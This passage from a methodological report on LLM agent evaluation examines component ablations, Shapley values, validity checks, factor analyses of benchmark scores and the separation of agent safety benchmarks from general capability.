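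With Llama-3.1-8B, tool use alone averaged 0.233 over ten repetitions, and all five components together averaged 0.177. Tool use alone scored higher in eight of the ten. Liu had picked it as the best combination after seeing the first repetition, which biases the comparison slightly in its favor, but the difference remained significant when that repetition was excluded.

Two of the components also give a real example of misleading removal tests. These are the scores from the first repetition:

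| Components | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Tool use | 0.284 |
| Tool use and reasoning format | 0.217 |
| Tool use and reflection | 0.212 |
| Tool use, reasoning format and reflection | 0.271 |

Removing either the reasoning format or reflection from the setup in the last row lowers the score by more than 0.05, so someone who tested one removal at a time would keep both. But removing both raises the score. Over all ten repetitions the pattern was the same, though much weaker, with falls of 0.027 and 0.005 and a rise of 0.013.

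The Shapley values for Llama-3.1-8B were 0.177 for tool use, 0.028 for the reasoning format, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. Adding the planning block lowered the score in 15 of the 16 combinations of the other four blocks. The value for tool use is inflated because its block also contained the instructions for submitting an answer. No combination without that block scored above 0.1.

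On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, combining tool use, the reasoning format and reflection worked best, solving 43% of the problems. All five components together solved 24%, and tool use alone solved 22%. Adding only reflection to tool use raised the score to 33%, whereas the same addition had lowered the score on HotpotQA.

Results changed again with larger models. On HotpotQA, adding reflection to tool use lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.072 and raised Llama-3.1-70B's by 0.072. Yet reflection's Shapley value barely changed, from 0.004 at 8B to about −0.001 at 70B, because reflection helped in some combinations and hurt in others. Since a Shapley value averages over all combinations, it can hide a large effect in the one that a developer plans to use. Planning's Shapley value stayed negative at 70B, at about −0.023, though the 70B scores come from one repetition.

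For Claude Haiku 4.5, the eight combinations that Liu tested all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Liu suggests that extra components harm a more capable model less. But a capable model may also have little use for planning or memory on short questions with a limit of four steps. On longer programming tasks, components still affect newer models' scores. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that adding subagents (helper agents with their own instructions) for specific tasks raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 4.5. It also reports that general-purpose subagents and compressing the context lowered both models' scores.

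The results also depend on how the prompts are worded. Liu wrote three versions of the prompt blocks with the same meaning. Tool use alone beat the full set in all three, but the rankings of six combinations agreed only weakly between versions, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.49. Planning's negative value is therefore partly due to the wording of its instructions.

### From a component to an ability

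A model can still plan after its planning prompt is removed, so Liu's result doesn't show that planning doesn't help or that Llama can't plan. Fan and colleagues describe their results as the effect of one planning scaffold rather than of planning as a way of reasoning. An agent may also write a plan and not follow it, as *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* warns, so a planning component can produce good plans that have no effect on the run.

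An experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues shows how much a component and an ability can differ. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on the planning phases of 576 successful runs by another model, without showing it how those plans were carried out.

| Model | Without a planning step | With a planning step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| After training on planning | 53.8% | 53.2% |

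Before the model was trained on plans, removing the planning step would have lowered its success rate by 5.4 points. After training, removing the step would have raised the rate slightly. Anyone who used this effect to measure planning ability would conclude that the training had made the model worse at planning, even though its success rate without a planning step had risen by 11 points.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the habits of planning but not how to use a separate plan, since its training never showed one being carried out. That is plausible, but the model may instead have become better at navigating a codebase in this particular harness, because the training data contained about 25 turns per planning phase and much of that was probably exploring code. In either case, the planning step no longer measured whatever had improved.

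Developers see the same thing when they upgrade a model. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described simplifying a harness for building complete applications. One component, which divided the work into stages of one feature each, had helped Claude Opus 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 could work coherently for more than two hours without it. A separate evaluator still helped with tasks at the limit of the model's ability but wasted money on easier ones. The engineer kept the planner because the agent built applications with fewer features without it. These are one person's judgments from a few runs, but they fit the results of Fan and colleagues. A component often helps most when the model lacks the matching ability, so if removing it has little effect, the model may already have that ability.

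With some agents there is nothing to remove. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, distinguish agents whose planning, tool use and memory come from outside software from "model-native" agents, which learned these abilities in training. They write the first kind as

a = f(π),

where π is the model's own way of choosing actions and f is the software that directs and restricts it. A developer can change f and leave π alone. In a model-native agent, the agent's way of choosing actions simply is π. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, for example, learned to plan within their own reasoning, and no planning module exists that someone could take out and give to another model. A tester can still hand such a model a finished plan, but it may go on to make its own.

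I find the usual defense of component tests convincing. They measure what a design choice contributes, which is often what a developer needs to know. The Anthropic engineer's first harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent working alone, so it was worth finding out which parts justified their cost, whatever abilities they corresponded to. Liu's results give anyone building an agent on Llama-3.1-8B a good reason to leave out that planning prompt. But these tests support a claim about a model's planning only if the model does its planning in the component being tested.

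## Whether the scores behave like separate abilities

A planning score and a retrieval score may measure the same thing despite their different names. If the models that do well on one always do well on the other, a developer learns little more from both scores than from one. Psychologists investigate this by comparing scores across many people, and researchers can do the same with language models.

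### Agreement between tests

Two tests of the same ability should give similar results for the same models, which psychologists call convergent validity. Their results should be less similar to those from tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. Researchers usually measure both with correlations. A correlation is 1 if two scores rise and fall exactly together, and about 0 if one score doesn't help predict the other.

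Two tests can also agree just because they ask for answers in the same way. If both require JSON, a model that often misplaces a bracket will do badly on both, whatever they are supposed to measure. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two abilities by at least two methods each and putting all the correlations in one grid, the "multitrait-multimethod matrix". Here are three invented sets of results for planning and retrieval, each tested in text and in JSON:

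| Pair of scores | Separate abilities | Mostly format | One general ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning in text, planning in JSON | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Retrieval in text, retrieval in JSON | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Planning in text, retrieval in text | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Planning in JSON, retrieval in JSON | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Planning in text, retrieval in JSON | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

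If the abilities are separate, scores for planning in text agree much better with scores for planning in JSON (0.80) than with scores for retrieval in text (0.35). If the scores mostly reflect format, this pattern reverses. If they reflect one general ability, the two planning tests still agree at 0.80, so a researcher who checked only those two would wrongly conclude that they measure planning specifically.

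### How much the answer format matters

T-Eval's scores would nearly fill such a grid, because the benchmark tests every ability except "review" in both text and JSON. Its "instruct" ability consists of writing a tool request in the required format. *ToLeaP* gives these scores for two older models:

| Model | Instruct, text | Instruct, JSON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 68.71 | 0.25 |
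| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.59 | 98.67 |

The models look equally good in text, but in JSON one is nearly perfect and the other, Llama, almost never succeeds. Averaging the two formats would give Llama a score of about 34, which doesn't reflect its performance in either.

We would expect format to have some effect here, since "instruct" is partly a test of formatting. But Qwen's retrieval score was also much lower in JSON than in text. JSON therefore doesn't lower every score by a fixed amount that one could add back.

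A bug may explain part of Llama's failure. According to *ToLeaP*, T-Eval's prompt template for Llama 2 models had a backwards slash in the marker that ends the user's turn, so the models received badly formatted prompts. Another benchmark, SealTools, cut answers off at 256 tokens, before many models had finished. Faults like these can also make different abilities look alike, because they may lower a model's scores on several tests at once.

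Two models are far too few to calculate a correlation. Anyone who added more models to the grid would also have to account for three of T-Eval's JSON scores coming from the same answers.

Test format still affects newer models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three tests that psychologists use with people, including Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The models attempted 200 of these puzzles in text, once with eight answer options and once without. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models from 2025.

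| Model | With options | Without options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5 | 54.0 | 60.5 |

On the same puzzles, GPT-5 did worst of the three models with options and best without them. The options may not be the only reason, because Haznitrama and colleagues had switched off step-by-step reasoning for Claude and Grok, which otherwise ran out of space for their answers. In a separate comparison, they found that switching it off helped models considerably when there were options, but not consistently when there were none.

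### The general factor

Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations between many tests with a few hidden dimensions, called factors. The simplest version has one:

scoreᵢⱼ = λⱼ × gᵢ + uᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the general strength of model i, and λⱼ, the loading, measures how much test j depends on it. The last term, uᵢⱼ, covers luck and whatever is specific to that test. If all scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Two planning tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If they correlate at 0.85 instead, they have something in common besides general strength, which may be planning or just a shared format.

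Researchers often report the share of variation in scores along the largest dimension, but this figure can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that there are two tests of planning and two of retrieval. Every pair might correlate at 0.6, or tests of the same ability might correlate at 0.8 and tests of different abilities at 0.5.

| Dimension | Every pair at 0.6 | 0.8 within an ability, 0.5 between |
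| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest | 70% | 70% |
| Next | 10% | 20% |
| Next | 10% | 5% |
| Smallest | 10% | 5% |

The largest dimension accounts for 70% of the variation in both columns, but only the right-hand column shows any sign of separate abilities, in the second dimension that accounts for 20%. Researchers often keep a dimension only if it accounts for more than a single test's share of the variation, which is 25% with four tests. Under this rule, they would report one factor in both cases.

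Analyses of real benchmarks find one very large factor. Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used July 2026 scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. One component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Kearns had earlier analyzed results from a leaderboard of open models and found a factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests share.

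These are not three independent confirmations. Haznitrama and colleagues and Zhu both took their scores from the same website, Artificial Analysis. The figure of 79.4% is also largely another way of saying that the benchmarks are strongly correlated. Their average correlation was 0.79, and if every pair of the 12 had correlated at exactly that level, the largest dimension would have held

(1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12 = 81%.

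The next factor accounted for about 8%. Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than random data would normally produce, about 13% here, so only one remained. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks, and notes that the number depends on the rule for keeping factors as well as on the data.

### Newer and larger models are better at everything

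Among children aged 5 to 15, reading and sprinting ability are strongly correlated because both improve with age. They are still separate abilities, and the correlation would be much weaker among children of the same age. Release date and size play a similar role for language models, since newer and larger models tend to be better at most things.

Statisticians can estimate what is left of a correlation after taking such a variable into account. If r is the correlation between two tests, and a and b are their correlations with release date, what remains is

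(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Suppose planning and retrieval scores correlate at 0.75 with each other, and each correlates at 0.7 with release date. After controlling for release date, the correlation between the two scores is (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.51.

Kearns argues that factor analyses of language models often measure the models' size. The methods were designed for people, whose abilities aren't determined by a known design parameter like size. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on the usual relationship between size and performance.

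Zhu used release date instead, because companies mostly don't publish the sizes of their best models. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing its influence lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7. By Zhu's rule, there was still only one factor. So release date probably inflates the general factor but doesn't fully explain it.

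If newer models plan better, adjusting the scores for release date also removes some real differences in planning ability, along with whatever else changed over time. Zhu accepts this and treats the adjusted scores as a way to compare models released at about the same time, which is the comparison a developer has to make when choosing among current models.

### Whether several factors predict better than one

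A second dimension may be useful even if it is too small to count as a factor. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores in two ways, from the plain average of the other 11 benchmarks' scores and from three factors estimated from those scores.

The most interesting targets were four "economic" benchmarks, which involve professional work or agent tasks such as using a command line or serving bank customers. The plain average explained 77% of the variation in their scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would easily produce, and it was about the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model.

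Those results come from linear methods, which predict a score as a weighted sum of the inputs. With tree-based methods, which repeatedly split the models into groups and predict each group's average, the plain average did better than the three factors. I put more weight on the linear results because the tree-based methods made larger errors with both sets of inputs. But Zhu's plan didn't specify in advance which method would count, which weakens the result.

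Three factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks better than the plain average did. This suggests that models differ in more than overall strength, but not that there is a separate ability for economic work.

### Overall strength or separate abilities

These results may mean that separate scores add little. If an average of other benchmarks predicts 77% of the variation in a new one, someone choosing a model could mostly rely on the average. A benchmark presented as a planning test would then need evidence that it predicts something the average doesn't.

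The other reading is that correlations between models reveal little about what happens inside any one of them. Expensive cars tend to have both better engines and better brakes, so the quality of the two is correlated across cars, even though they are separate parts that can fail separately. Similarly, spending more on training may improve both planning and retrieval, even if they depend on quite different things inside the model.

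In line with the second reading, Freiesleben holds that a general factor can usefully summarize how abilities vary together without being a real thing that causes the scores. The psychologist Denny Borsboom has proposed a stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the ability it measures exists and causes the results. Freiesleben thinks this standard is hard to defend for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as recalling the location of Paris or doing simple addition. But the lack of evidence for broader mechanisms also counts against a distinct planning mechanism, so it doesn't favor separate abilities over a general one.

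Some scores do seem to measure a separate ability. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on the image version of the pattern puzzles correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual reasoning, but at only 0.09 with an average of general benchmarks. However, the 0.87 correlation is based on six models, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. Their other two tests correlated at only 0.43 and 0.24 with the benchmarks they had matched them with, and neither correlation was statistically significant. The average of all three tests correlated at 0.86 with the general benchmarks.

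I think the first reading is right for ranking models of different ages and sizes, where overall strength matters most. But a developer repairing an agent may still need to distinguish planning from retrieval, and experiments that change the plan or supply the right skill are much better evidence for that than a correlation across models.

### Separating safety from general capability

Research on agent safety shows how much work it takes to separate a named trait from general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They also gave the models two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and controlled for those results when comparing the safety scores with other measures.

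The AgentHarm benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. After the adjustment, its safety score correlated at 0.72 with a test of whether models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safety training. This is good convergent evidence, because both tests concern harmful requests. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, because the comparison covered only 19 models from eight developers.

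The discriminant evidence is weaker. After Wang and colleagues controlled for knowledge, none of the three safety benchmarks with data on enough models was clearly related to success at ordinary customer service tasks. But they estimate that their sample could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest safety score in the main comparison, 0.89. It may have refused the harmful tasks or been unable to finish them. Adjusting for knowledge, as measured by MMLU and GPQA, doesn't distinguish these explanations, because those benchmarks don't test planning or tool use.

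Another of the benchmarks, R-Judge, asks models to label records of agent runs as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision and recall for the "unsafe" label. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. It outscores five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

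The choice of score also changed how much safety seemed to depend on knowledge. On R-Judge, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. Both scores come from the same answers, so a researcher could have concluded that R-Judge measures mostly general capability or very little of it.

Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. With seven models, they found what looked like a trade-off between AgentHarm and that second R-Judge score, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

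The median correlation between the safety benchmarks was 0.22, compared with an average of 0.79 between Zhu's capability benchmarks. Language models therefore do not show a strong general factor on every set of tests.

### Testing agent abilities directly

Many benchmarks lack such checks. Zhu cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests when comparing models.

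None of the studies discussed here has filled in a full grid or run a factor analysis with scores for agent abilities such as planning, retrieval and feedback adaptation. Zhu comes closest by including agent benchmarks, but the scores on those benchmarks are for whole tasks. Sun and colleagues published Agent Planning Benchmark scores for 12 models from 2024 and 2025, and the table shows rank correlations calculated for this report from those scores. "Refusing" is the average over four kinds of impossible request, with 100 cases of each.

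| | Next steps | Replacing a broken tool | Refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole plans | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Next steps | – | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Replacing a broken tool | – | – | −0.04 |

The whole-plan and next-step tests rank the models almost identically (the earlier figure of 0.93 covered only the tasks that both tests share), but every model scored higher on next steps. Both can be true because a correlation doesn't depend on the general level of the scores. If the whole-plan test were simply harder, every model would score lower on it, and the ranking could stay the same.

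Sun and colleagues also distinguish between reacting to the latest result and looking several actions ahead, and conclude that models are better at reacting. They base this partly on the drop in scores when a model has to predict three actions instead of one. But a single ability could produce that drop, because a model that gets each action right with probability p, independently of the others, gets all three right with probability p³.

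| Model | One action | Three actions | Three actions, predicted by p³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 67.3% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.3% | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.7% | 50.7% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 68.7% | 32.7% | 32.4% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 60.3% | 21.0% | 22.0% |

The formula's predictions are very close for four of the six models and within about six points for the other two. There may still be a separate ability to look ahead, but these scores can be explained without one. But models do much better on whole plans than the formula predicts.

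Replacing a broken tool and refusing impossible requests look more like separate abilities, because the correlation between their scores is −0.04. But with only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.55. The models' settings also differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which replaced the broken tool far less often than most of the others, ran with its reasoning switched off.

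The four kinds of impossible request can serve as a check on convergent validity, since a model that is good at noticing impossible tasks should notice all four kinds. Models that refused when information was missing also tended to refuse when a necessary tool was missing, with a correlation of 0.94. But the correlation between refusing when information was missing and refusing when an image was missing was −0.29. A single refusal score would hide differences like those in Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, where the model refused 65% of requests with missing information and 11% of those with missing images.

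Even this pattern depends on the three Gemini models. Without them, the correlation changes from −0.29 to 0.51. Models from one company often share weaknesses, so these 12 models provide less evidence than 12 unrelated ones would.

A better study could use existing tests. The Agent Planning Benchmark and ToolMaze both test how agents respond to a permanently broken tool, but one scores a single next action and the other scores a whole run. T-Eval and UltraTool both test whether a model can choose the right tool. Running several dozen models from many developers on all four would give two measures each of feedback adaptation and tool selection. If scores on the two broken-tool tests correlated no more strongly with each other than with scores on the tool-selection tests, there would be little reason to report feedback adaptation as a separate ability.
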